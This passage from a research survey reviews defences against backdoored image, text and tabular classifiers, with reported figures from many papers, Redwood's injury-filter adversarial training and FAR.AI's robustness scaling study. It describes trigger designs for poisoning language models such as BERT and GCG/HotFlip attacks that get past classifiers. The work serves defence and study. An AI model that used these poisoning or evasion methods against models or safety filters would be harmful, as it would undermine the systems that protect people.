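The idea rests on an observation by Mu and colleagues. They ran an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Against a clean network, the wrong answers were spread evenly, with about 11% in each of the nine wrong classes. Against a backdoored network, at least 40% of the adversarial examples were classified as the attacker's target class. This held for all ten choices of target class and for several kinds of trigger.

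Mu and colleagues then compared the images' features, the output of the network's last convolutional layer. With a warping trigger, the average distance between an image's triggered version and its adversarial version was 48.13 when the adversarial example came from a clean network and 15.85 when it came from the backdoored one. For three other triggers, the distance was 29% to 42% smaller with the backdoored network than with the clean one. They speculate that planting a backdoor creates neurons that respond to the trigger, and that the gradient search activates the same neurons because doing so is the easiest way to change the network's answer.

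A linear classifier shows why this might happen. Suppose it gives 100 ordinary pixels a weight of 1 each and a trigger pixel a weight of 10. If the total length of the change is limited, an opponent does best by changing each pixel in proportion to its weight, so the trigger pixel moves ten times as far as any other. The trigger pixel's change is then 10/√200, or 71%, of the total length.

Mu and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers. If r is the adversarial change and r_P the part of it along the trigger P, then

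|r_P| / |r| ≥ (√2 − 1)a / √( (√2 − 1)²a² + (a + c)² )

Here a is the number of poisoned images times |P|², and c shrinks as the classifier separates the clean images by a wider margin. However large a is, the right-hand side never exceeds 0.38, so the paper's conclusion that the change is "very similar to the trigger" is too strong. Still, 0.38 is far above the average for a random direction in a CIFAR-10 image, which is under 0.02.

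The feature distances are also weaker evidence than they look, because a network tends to give similar features to any images it puts in the same class. In Mu's plots, ordinary pictures of the target class lay near the triggered and adversarial ones too. A better test is whether training on the adversarial examples removes the backdoor.

### Adversarial fine-tuning and progressive erasing

In the simplest version, adversarial fine-tuning, the defender has the backdoored network and clean images amounting to about 5% of the training set. The defender makes adversarial examples from these images and trains the network further on them, with correct labels. If the adversarial examples resemble triggered images, the network learns that something like the trigger can appear on a dog, a ship or a truck, which breaks the trigger's link with a single class. This training lowers clean accuracy, so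 the defender then trains the network on the unaltered images to restore it.

Progressive backdoor erasing is for a defender who has the poisoned training set and no images known to be clean. The defender draws a random sample, poison included, and uses it for the two rounds of training above. Every training image then goes through both the original network and the partly repaired one. If a and a′ are their raw outputs, the defender computes the cosine similarity

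S = (a · a′) / (|a| |a′|)

The backdoored network assigns a mislabelled poisoned image to the target class, while the repaired network should classify it by what it actually shows, so S should be low. The defender takes the images with the highest S as the next sample and repeats the process, keeping only the top 10% or 20% at first and about 70% later.

Mu and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. The table gives attack success rates.

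| Trigger | Before repair | Repair with clean images | Repair with only the poisoned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 1.09% | 11.30% |
| Blended pattern | 100% | 0.93% | 1.16% |
| Sinusoidal stripes | 98.96% | 1.39% | 1.76% |
| Trigger that varies with the image | 99.24% | 1.12% | 1.12% |
| Smooth warp (WaNet) | 99.50% | 0.46% | 0.86% |

Average clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 93.8% when the repair used clean images and to 93.5% when it did not. The patch is again the hardest trigger to remove when the data are poisoned, because the few patched images that the ranking misses are enough to preserve the backdoor. On German traffic signs, the patch still worked 12.31% of the time after repair without clean images, and clean accuracy fell from 99.02% to 90.13%.

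These results probably overstate how well the method works. Mu and colleagues chose the settings of the adversarial search separately for each backdoor attack, and a real defender does not know which attack to expect. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), reports quite different figures for progressive erasing against the CIFAR-10 patch, with 3.41% attack success but only 87.91% clean accuracy. In *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) could not get satisfactory results from progressive erasing, because the code was not public and the original paper left out important settings.

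### One alteration for every image

Zeng and colleagues had already written backdoor removal as a min-max problem in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021). Their method, I-BAU, looks for a single alteration δ that fools the network on as many clean images as possible, much as one fixed trigger would:

min over θ of max over δ ∈ S of (1/n) Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

Ordinary adversarial training, by contrast, picks a separate δ for each image.

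According to Wei and colleagues, simply training against each δ as it is found gives very unstable results. This is partly because the worst δ shifts whenever the network changes. The implicit hypergradient adds an estimate of that shift's effect to each training step.

The I-BAU paper reports that its method was the only defence tested that worked against all eleven backdoor attacks. The method could work with 100 clean images, and took an average of 7.35 seconds in the standard case of one trigger and one target.

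I-BAU did worse in some later tests. The method assumes that one trigger works on every image, so a trigger that varies with the image should be harder to remove. On CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues found that such a trigger still succeeded 63.36% of the time after I-BAU, while Niu and colleagues found 2.04% for the same type of attack on the same dataset. Such a large gap suggests that the result depends heavily on the settings. The assumption can't be the only problem, because in Wei and colleagues' tests on Tiny ImageNet, even a fixed patch still succeeded 98.31% of the time after I-BAU.

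### Shared adversarial unlearning

Wei and colleagues started from the observation that most adversarial examples are unrelated to the backdoor. In one of their runs on Tiny ImageNet, the share of images that could still be turned into adversarial examples was 96.41 percentage points higher than the share on which the trigger worked. Plain adversarial fine-tuning trains against all of these examples, which wastes effort and lowers clean accuracy.

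To narrow the search, they compare the network under repair with a frozen copy of the backdoored one. Suppose the repaired network still classifies a triggered stop sign as "speed limit". The backdoored copy makes the same mistake, because the attacker trained it to. So if the trigger lies within the perturbation set, any triggered image that still works is a shared adversarial example, meaning that both networks assign it the same wrong class. An altered image that the two networks classify differently can't be a working triggered image.

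The method alternates between finding shared examples and unlearning them. For each clean image xᵢ with label yᵢ, it first searches for

δᵢ* = argmax over δ ∈ S of [ λ₃ L_adv + λ₄ L_share ]

L_adv is the average of the two networks' ordinary losses on xᵢ + δ, so raising it pushes both towards a wrong answer. L_share is the negative of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two networks' predicted probabilities differ, so raising it makes their predictions more alike.

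The repaired network's parameters θ then change to reduce

(1/N) Σ [ λ₁ L_cl(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) + λ₂ L_sar(xᵢ + δᵢ*, yᵢ; θ) ]

L_cl is the ordinary loss on the clean image, which preserves clean accuracy. L_sar does the unlearning. If the backdoored copy classifies the altered image correctly, L_sar is zero. If it gives a wrong class ỹ,

L_sar = −log(1 − p_ỹ)

where p_ỹ is the probability that the repaired network gives to that same wrong class. If the repaired network gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.9 on an altered stop sign, the loss is 2.30. At 0.1, it is only 0.11.

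Wei and colleagues set λ₃ to 0.01 and the other weights to 1. They used five PGD steps, which together could change each pixel by up to 51, more than six times the usual limit of 8. Both methods in the table used clean images equal to 5% of the training data, and the attackers had poisoned 10%. The figures are averages over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on the other datasets.

| Dataset and network | Attack success: before / I-BAU / shared unlearning | Clean accuracy: before / I-BAU / shared unlearning |
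|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.91% / 15.32% / 2.51% | 91.04% / 88.87% / 90.41% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 94.88% / 44.48% / 3.92% | 86.54% / 85.71% / 84.96% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 90.89% / 17.85% / 0.71% | 97.79% / 96.38% / 97.28% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 99.06% / 84.18% / 14.62% | 56.28% / 52.62% / 52.51% |

They also replaced each half of the method in turn with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training. Against a blended trigger on Tiny ImageNet, the full method left 1.02% attack success and 51.47% clean accuracy. With the shared search but ordinary training on the adversarial examples it found, attack success was 1.77%, but clean accuracy dropped to 38.35%. With an ordinary search and the unlearning loss, attack success was 69.22%. The shared search therefore removes the backdoor, and the unlearning loss limits the damage to accuracy.

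In the same test, the attack still succeeded 38.03% of the time after ordinary adversarial training. Mu and colleagues had reported a 1.19% attack success rate after adversarial fine-tuning against a blended trigger on Tiny ImageNet, with settings chosen for that attack.

The clean images used for repair can be computer-generated. When Wei and colleagues replaced all the real ones with generated lookalikes, a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 succeeded 1.01% of the time after repair, and clean accuracy was about one percentage point lower than with real images. The method also worked when half of CIFAR-10 was poisoned. After repair, the patch succeeded 2.31% of the time and the blended trigger 4.63%.

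With a smooth, low-frequency trigger on traffic signs, the repaired network put 0.37% of triggered signs in the target class but classified only 16.89% of them correctly. The unlearning loss allows this because it penalises the repaired network only for repeating the backdoored copy's mistake, not for making a different one. This outcome would still serve an attacker who only wants a car to miss a stop sign.

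### When the search can't imitate the trigger

After shared unlearning on Tiny ImageNet, the WaNet warp still worked 85.75% of the time, while the other five attacks averaged 0.40%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the size of the trigger explains why WaNet survived. Its largest pixel change averaged about 89 on Tiny ImageNet, above the defence's budget of 51. On CIFAR-10, where the defence worked, it averaged about 44.

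Trigger size alone doesn't explain the failure. On Tiny ImageNet, another trigger that varies with the image also exceeded the budget, its largest change averaging about 110, yet shared unlearning cut its success rate to 0.11%. Patches also exceed the budget. For a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues measured a feature distance of 38.75 between a triggered image and a shared adversarial example, compared with 80.55 for an ordinary adversarial example. The search could not reproduce the patch, but it found a smaller change with a similar effect inside the network.

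The kind of alteration also matters. Wei and colleagues repeated the repair on Tiny ImageNet with small warps instead of pixel changes, and then with one of four kinds of alteration picked at random for each batch.

| Trigger | Before repair | Pixel changes | Small warps | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 0.53% | 99.81% | 0.49% |
| Faint trigger that varies with the image | 97.71% | 0.11% | 79.72% | 0.05% |
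| Smooth warp (WaNet) | 99.49% | 85.75% | 0.70% | 0.15% |

This reverses what Gao and colleagues found when they trained networks from scratch on poisoned data, where warps stopped the networks from learning patch triggers and pixel changes worked against blended ones. The likely reason is that the alteration has to spoil the trigger during training from scratch, so that the network can't learn it, but has to stand in for the trigger during repair. Warping a photograph can distort a patch that is already there but can't produce one. The mixture suits a defender who doesn't know the trigger, although it lowered clean accuracy by about two to four points compared with pixel changes in these tests.

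An attacker could also try to make the search fail by adversarially training the backdoored network before handing it over. Wei and colleagues tried this with three attacks on CIFAR-10, and shared unlearning still cut average attack success from 96.52% to 2.44%. But the test was not very demanding, because the attacker had trained against changes of at most 8 per pixel while the defender searched up to 51.

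### Finding the poisoned images by attacking them

A defender with only the poisoned training set can also run an adversarial attack on images that already contain the trigger. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for six backdoors on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. Triggered images took more PGD steps than clean ones to change class. When they did change, at least 40% went back to their true class, perhaps because the attack had switched off the neurons that respond to the trigger.

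Their defence uses both facts. It trains a network on all the data, attacks every training image, and treats the images that take the most steps to change class as poisoned. It relabels these images with the class they moved to and trains again. The defender doesn't know how many images are poisoned, so the method starts by relabelling 20% and lowers the share until clean accuracy stops improving.

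With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, average attack success fell from 99.73% to 0.33%, and clean accuracy fell from 86.8% to 85.0%. On traffic signs, attack success fell from 99.62% to 0.08% with almost no loss of accuracy. The defence was less effective when only 1% of the data was poisoned, because the backdoor was weaker and its images stood out less.

Zhao and Wressnegger's earlier filter also relied on triggered images resisting adversarial changes, but it missed almost all blended triggers. Yin and colleagues caught 97.26% of the blended images and wrongly flagged only 1.12% of clean ones. They ran their attack until the class changed, whereas Zhao and Wressnegger allowed a change of only 2 per pixel, which may be too small to separate triggered images from clean ones.

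Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train a Backdoor-Robust Model on a Poisoned Dataset*, use the difference to pick out clean images instead. Their method, AdvrBD, puts an adversarial patch at a random place on each training image and measures how much the network's predictions change. The images whose predictions change most are probably clean. AdvrBD makes the network unlearn those images while it keeps learning the rest, and repeats this until the network has lost most of its accuracy on the normal task but still responds to the trigger. It then treats as clean every image that this network misclassifies, and trains a new network on those images alone.

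With 5% of the data poisoned, the average success rate of five attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.36% to 0.53%, and clean accuracy fell from 87.12% to 85.14%. Clean accuracy also fell by less than two points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On Imagenette, a ten-class dataset with only 9,469 training images, it fell from 94.14% to 70.20%. Pu and colleagues attribute this larger drop to the dataset's small size, which makes each discarded image matter more.

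The evidence for AdvrBD warrants some caution. Attack success was exactly 0.00% in 18 of the 20 combinations of attack and dataset, which is odd because even a network trained on clean data sometimes mistakes another class for the target. The paper's theorem that poisoned images resist perturbation also applies only as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones, whereas the experiments used only 5%.

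### Defending against both attacks at once

Removing a backdoor with adversarial examples doesn't necessarily make a network robust to them. Wei and colleagues found that their repaired networks still had a high error rate on adversarial examples at the large budget the repair uses. Niu and colleagues designed a single procedure, progressive unified defence, to protect against both backdoors and adversarial examples.

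This method builds on progressive erasing but needs only the backdoored network and a small, possibly poisoned sample of data. In the first rounds, the adversarial examples mostly resemble triggered images, so training on them weakens the backdoor. As the backdoor fades, the adversarial examples spread over the other classes, and the same step becomes ordinary adversarial training. The method also averages the networks from successive rounds, which earlier work had found to improve adversarial robustness. A separate statistical filter helps find poisoned images, and the network then unlearns them directly.

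The extra statistical filter mattered most for patches. Of 500 patched images in the sample, comparing the two networks' predictions caught 455, the filter caught 488, and the two together caught 499. When the sample was a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, attack success after repair was 1.44% for the patch and below 1% for the four other triggers. Clean accuracy was between 92.0% and 94.1%. On ten ImageNet classes, the highest attack success rate was 1.52%.

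Accuracy on adversarial examples rose with each round and ended well above that of progressive erasing. Niu and colleagues consider this accuracy competitive with dedicated adversarial defences, but they measured it with PGD attacks, and a network that withstands PGD may still fail against a stronger attack.

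## What changes when the inputs to a classifier are text?

Adversarial training is harder to apply to text than to images because words come from a fixed vocabulary and can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after every pixel's brightness has changed by up to 8 levels, but changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Several substitutes for the image method make text classifiers more robust to attacks like the ones used in training, and one has removed backdoors triggered by single words. Their protection against other kinds of attack is inconsistent.

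### One sentence and three edits

Suppose a classifier sorts film comments into positive and negative, and one comment reads "I was happy with this film." The typo and the trigger in the table come from *Natural Backdoor Attack on Text Data* (2020).

| Edited comment | Characters added | Correct label | What the edit does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was happyy with this film." | 1 | Positive | A typo that may fool an ordinary classifier |
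| "I was unhappy with this film." | 2 | Negative | Reverses the meaning |
| "Wow! I was happy with this film." | 5, with the space | Positive | Activates a backdoor, if an attacker has taught the model that "Wow!" means "negative" |

In image classification, adversarial training gives every altered picture its original label. If a defender did the same with every text edit of up to five characters, those edits would include adding the trigger, but also changing "happy" to "unhappy", so the classifier would learn to label an unhappy comment as positive. A limit of one character avoids that mistake here but excludes the trigger. The size of an edit therefore doesn't reliably show whether the label should stay the same.

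The search is also harder. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The defender can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers, but a step along it almost never reaches another token's embedding. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the current token were at (0.5, 0.5), and the gradient were (1, −2). Moving downhill with a step size of 0.1 would lead to (0.4, 0.7), where there is probably no token. The token nearest to the new point is often the one the defender started from.

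### Four substitutes

One option is to list the permitted substitutions in advance, such as "pleased" or "glad" for "happy", and train on the most damaging combination. This keeps the text readable and usually preserves the label. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and a ten-word sentence with four alternatives for each word has 5¹⁰ versions, or nearly ten million. The list also excludes insertions and changes of word order, so this training would never add "Wow!" to a sentence.

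Another option is to perturb the words' embeddings instead of the words themselves. PGD then works as it does on images, and the search takes little compute. But the altered embeddings do not correspond to any sentence that someone could type. Other real words may lie well outside the perturbation budget, and words with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings because people use them in similar contexts. Casper and colleagues' latent adversarial training applies the same idea to activations deeper inside the model.

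Gradient-guided token search uses the gradient but always ends on real tokens. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, use a version called HotFlip, which picks the replacement token w by

w = argmin over w ∈ V of (e_w − e_t)ᵀ ∇L

V is the vocabulary, e_t is the embedding of the current token, e_w is the embedding of a candidate, and L is a loss that falls as the search gets closer to its goal. With the gradient (1, −2) from before, a candidate at (0.6, 0.6) scores 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. A candidate at (−0.5, 0.9) scores −1.0 − 0.8 = −1.8, which looks much better, but this score is less reliable because the candidate is far from the current token and the gradient only describes the loss nearby. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used attack, therefore uses the scores only to make a shortlist. It tests the most promising swaps on the model itself, keeps the best one, and repeats.

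Searching for the tokens of a backdoor trigger takes a lot of computation and tends to produce gibberish. The defender also has to choose how many tokens to look for and where to put them. *BEEAR* (2024) reports that, in generative models, such a search did little to remove a backdoor when the chosen length or position didn't match the trigger's.

Human adversaries can rewrite a sentence however they like and judge whether its meaning has changed. But they are slow and expensive, and they find only the failures they think of.

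### Redwood's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a large project by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that used human adversaries. The researchers wanted a system that would never make one particular kind of mistake, whatever its input. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier checked whether the new sentence described someone being injured, and the system kept generating new sentences until the classifier accepted one. Injuries stood in for the catastrophic actions that a more powerful AI system might take. Nobody had planted a backdoor, but the problem was similar to defending against an unknown trigger, because any text might make the classifier fail.

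The researchers paid people to label the passages, since no program could reliably tell whether a sentence implied an injury. Their definition covered any new harm at least as bad as a cut or bruise, including illness and death. The first classifier had 304 million parameters and trained on 166,210 passages. Three rounds of attack followed:

- **Writing by hand.** Contractors wrote passages and checked the classifier's score for each one. They could submit a passage if they believed it contained an injury and the classifier scored it below 0.05. This added 1,492 training passages.
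- **Paraphrasing.** GPT-3, a language model, reworded the handwritten passages. The researchers kept paraphrases that got past the classifier and had people label them, which added 12,514 more.
- **Rewriting with a tool.** Contractors edited existing passages using an interface that highlighted the most influential tokens and suggested replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. This combined human judgement with a form of token search and added 4,904 passages.

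After each round, the researchers added the new data to the training set, removed an equal number of the original passages to keep its size constant, and trained a new classifier. They then measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find one new failure.

| | First classifier | Classifier after all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rewriting tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

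Adversarial training roughly doubled the time it took to find a failure, although the 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67 minutes). The tool saved the contractors about a third of their time, or slightly more. The tenfold gain that an early version of the paper reported for the tool came from an informal test with one contractor.

Performance on ordinary text stayed the same. The final system rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.002, and so discarded around a quarter of harmless passages. Human judges still preferred its sentences to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the first classifier, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. In a test set of 100,033 ordinary passages, 2,447 contained injuries, and each classifier missed two or three of them.

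Those misses also show that adversarial training did not make the system measurably safer on ordinary stories. The language model alone produced an injury about 2.4% of the time. Filtering with the first classifier, before any adversarial training, cut this to roughly 0.003%, mostly because the threshold was strict. The estimate for the final classifier was 0.002%, but with so few failures the difference could easily be chance.

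Many of the remaining failures were borderline. The worst in a sample of ten against the first classifier had a character exclaim that an injured hand was "your only one". The worst in a similar sample against the final classifier described a dead woman meeting her father in the afterlife, which implies only that he had died too. But Ziegler and colleagues could still construct passages with direct injuries when they used the tool themselves. After publication, a Redwood researcher built one in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. It took about 40 minutes to find, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

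Ziegler later called the results "a little bit disappointing" in an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. The team had hoped for much higher reliability. It had made some progress against the kinds of attack used in training, but Ziegler thought it had probably made little progress against some other kinds.

The researchers also came to regret the positive tone of their first announcement. They suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' habits, which would make those attacks harder without making the classifier more reliable elsewhere. They had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites, so contractors could reuse a trick many times. They did not rule out adversarial training, since a larger model, more frequent updates and more blatant training examples might all have helped.

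### Does protection carry over to other attacks?

Automatic attacks make it possible to test this on many more models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI, another AI safety organisation, studied classifiers with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. Their tasks included detecting spam and judging film reviews. The main attack used GCG to add ten tokens to the end of each text. They assumed these tokens would not change the correct label. The design of two tasks guaranteed this, and they checked samples from the other tasks by hand.

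Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise finds that size does not consistently protect generative models.

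Adversarial training helped much more. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean data. On several tasks, the attack success rate dropped from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas with images it commonly falls.

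How well this protection carried over depended on how the new attack differed from the one in training.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG tokens at the end | BEAST, a weaker search that also adds tokens at the end | Protection carried over at every model size |
| Random tokens at the end | GCG tokens at the end | Success fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models, with less benefit for large ones |
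| GCG tokens at the end | GCG tokens 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones gained less |
| GCG tokens at the end | GCG tokens at the start | No model was reliably protected |

The researchers ran the test with tokens at the start just once per model because of its cost. The result is still a bad sign for defending against backdoors, since an attacker can place a trigger anywhere in a text. These models had no planted backdoors, so the test shows only how narrowly the training generalised.

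Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they used more overall. Extra computation also helped attackers more than defenders. On the spam task, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training of a given model, an attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling theirs. The defender was at an even greater disadvantage when the attack differed from the one used in training.

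Howe and colleagues see a possible long-term advantage for defenders. As models grew, attacks needed more compute relative to the training that defended against them. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation, because the attacker had the advantage at every model size they tested.

### Triggers made of words, grammar or style

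Backdoor triggers in text take more forms than an added word. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) describes several:

- a rare word or string of letters, such as "cf" or "mn"
- a fixed sentence or phrase
- a particular sentence structure
- a style, such as that of the Bible, which the attacker applies by paraphrasing the whole text
- a set of ordinary words that the attacker makes more common in one class, so that together they push the model towards it

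The same defence can be much more effective against some of these triggers than others. *Setting the Trap* (2023) compares ONION, which deletes words that look out of place to a language model, with a "honeypot", an extra module that absorbs the backdoor during training. Neither is a form of adversarial training. The table gives attack success rates.

| Trigger | No defence | ONION | Honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
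| Rare word | 100% | 21.86% | 6.56% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 91.35% | 7.71% |
| Style | 100% | 98.50% | 20.87% |
| Sentence structure | 100% | 100% | 22.90% |

ONION works fairly well only against rare-word triggers. It can miss a Biblical paraphrase because every word may look normal in its place. Adversarial training that searches one token at a time should have a similar weakness. It can find "cf" by chance, but changing a word or two won't turn a modern review into Biblical prose. A paraphrasing model or a human adversary could rewrite the review that way, but only if the search included that style.

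Attackers can use adversarial examples too. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023), adversarial examples cut the clean-label poison needed for an attack to 20% of the usual amount. They work on the same principle as Turner and colleagues' distorted images, which made the trigger the easiest cue to learn.

A defender who has to train on suspect text can try to disrupt the triggers first. *NCL* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to the training texts, then trains the model to give different versions of the same text similar internal features. The paper reports that this works against three types of textual backdoor. Like the random perturbations that Gao and colleagues tried on images, the method doesn't search for the worst-case change.

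### Repairing a text classifier with recovered triggers

Zhao and colleagues' defence is closer to the image repairs, because it searches for a trigger and then trains the model against it. It addresses attacks that plant a backdoor in a pre-trained language model before anyone adapts the model to a particular task. In such a model, the trigger replaces the normal internal representation of a text with one the attacker has chosen. The backdoor can survive when an unsuspecting user trains the model further, for example as a spam filter.

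Adding a trigger to a text left its representation with a similarity of 0.97 to the original in a clean model, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. In a backdoored model, the similarity was only 0.08, but different texts with the same trigger had a similarity of 0.99 to one another. The method therefore uses HotFlip to search for words that move the representations of texts far from the originals and close to one another. It then inserts these words into clean training texts, keeps the correct labels, and trains the classifier on both the original and modified texts.

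The table shows attack success rates for one attack on BERT, a widely used language model.

| Task | Clean model | Backdoored model | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 8.02% | 100% | 7.67% |
| Longer film reviews (IMDB) | 9.25% | 99.53% | 6.91% |
| Offensive language | 30.90% | 100% | 29.86% |
| News topics | 5.62% | 78.02% | 3.59% |

A model that never had a backdoor does no better than the 29.86% attack success rate for offensive language, so the remaining errors are probably the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Accuracy on clean text did not fall on any of these tasks. On the SST-2 reviews, ONION left the same attack with a 61.15% success rate and cut clean accuracy from 92.09% to 78.90%.

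These results cover only triggers made of single tokens or single words. The most thorough search found almost all of the single-token triggers, but only 77% to 86% of the whole-word triggers, which the model often splits into several tokens. The search took about an hour per model for two of the three attacks. Zhao and colleagues argue that the repair doesn't require finding every trigger, because all of them lead to the same abnormal region of the model's representations. But they also found that different triggers form separate clusters, so it is unclear why repairing the model against one trigger should always disable another.

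Using the correct labels in the repair matters. Some methods instead try to make the model forget the attacker's answer by raising its loss on triggered texts, which is called gradient ascent. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain how this can move a backdoor to another class. Let z_k be the model's raw score for class k, p_k its predicted probability, and y* the attacker's target. The gradients of the loss are

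∂L/∂z_y* = p_y* − 1, and ∂L/∂z_k = p_k for every other class

Gradient ascent lowers the target's score and raises all the others, with the most likely of the other classes rising most. Suppose a triggered sports story gets probabilities of 0.90 for business (the target), 0.06 for world news, 0.03 for sport and 0.01 for science. The score for world news rises twice as fast as the score for sport, so the story may end up under world news. A test that counts only "business" answers would then miss that the story is still misclassified, and the backdoor would appear to be gone.

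Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same probabilities and similar internal representations with and without the trigger. They also train it on clean texts with their correct labels. They report fewer shifted predictions than with existing methods. In principle, the procedure can handle any trigger a defender can add to a clean text, including a sentence structure. But the defender must already know the trigger or have reconstructed it, and a word search like the one in *Patronus* can't reconstruct a style.

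## Does adversarial training carry over to tables of features?

Adversarial training often protects classifiers that work on tables, such as those for credit scoring or intrusion detection, against adversarial examples. It works best when training alters rows the way a real attacker would, and it makes some models much less accurate on ordinary rows. Attackers can also plant backdoors in these classifiers, but there is hardly any evidence on whether adversarial training helps against them.

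### Rows that cannot exist

Each row of a table describes one loan application, network connection or program, and each column holds one feature. The columns have different types and scales. A loan record may contain an income in dollars, a term in months and a category such as home ownership, so a single budget of 8 would make no sense. Researchers usually rescale the columns first, for instance by dividing each by its standard deviation.

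An attacker also can't change every column. In the credit-scoring data that *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) provides for testing defences, the lender controls 19 of the 47 columns. Fraud detection has the same restriction, and *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) cites work on attacks that change only the editable variables.

Finally, rules connect the columns to one another. For example, the hostname in a web address can't be longer than the whole address. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) describes a botnet dataset in which the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection.

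The invented record below summarises traffic from a computer in a botnet, a group of infected machines that an attacker controls. Suppose the standard deviations are 9 connections, 100 bytes per connection and 4,000 total bytes, and the budget is 0.3 standard deviations per column.

| Record | Connections | Bytes per connection | Total bytes | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 300 | 6,000 | Yes |
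| After an ordinary perturbation | 17.3 | 330 | 7,200 | No |
| After a constrained perturbation | 20 | 330 | 6,600 | Yes |

The ordinary perturbation moves each column separately by the full budget. The resulting row has 17.3 connections, which is not a whole number, and its total of 7,200 bytes does not match 17.3 × 330, which is 5,709. The constrained perturbation adds 30 bytes of padding to each connection and recalculates the total, which rises by only 0.15 standard deviations. FENCE, an attack on botnet detectors, similarly changes the column with the largest gradient, updates the columns that depend on it, and searches for a change that keeps the whole row within the budget.

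Other attacks turn the rules into penalties. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) translates each rule into a function g(x) that equals zero only when the row obeys the rule. For the botnet rule, a suitable function would be

g(x) = | total bytes − connections × bytes per connection |

The impossible row above has a penalty of 1,491, and the possible one has 0. The attack tries to raise the classifier's loss while keeping the penalties low, then repairs the new row if it still breaks any rules.

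### Does training on impossible rows help?

Impossible rows are much faster to make than realistic ones. In the malware experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues, PGD took 0.002 seconds per example, while AIMED, an attack that modifies real Windows programs and checks that they still run, took 45 seconds. The researchers therefore tested whether training on PGD examples would protect a classifier against AIMED. The table gives accuracy under AIMED.

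| Classifier and realistic attack | Ordinary training | Training on PGD examples | Training on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet, FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet, FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet, FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

None of the PGD examples for the botnets satisfied the rules, but training on them protected the classifier completely. It also reduced performance on clean data less than training on the realistic FENCE examples did. On the Virut data, the area under the ROC curve, where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect ranking, fell from 79.96 to 78.75 with PGD training and to 71.91 with FENCE training.

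For malware, training on PGD examples barely helped. Training on examples from a genetic search that obeyed every rule the researchers had written down also barely helped. Accuracy was 75.75%, and using 6,000 of these examples instead of 1,500 made no difference. Training on real modified programs worked, and accuracy on clean files rose slightly, from 90.60% to 91.20%.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing how the attacks move the rows. PGD and FENCE moved botnet records in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.88, and both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443. In the malware data, the similarity between PGD and AIMED was only 0.39, and AIMED moved the programs much further. Training on impossible rows can therefore still help if they expose the same weakness as possible ones. The same study found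 partial protection for text, where edits are discrete. Training on misspelled film reviews raised accuracy against synonym swaps from 5.49% to 9.34%, while training on the swaps themselves raised it to 17.72%.

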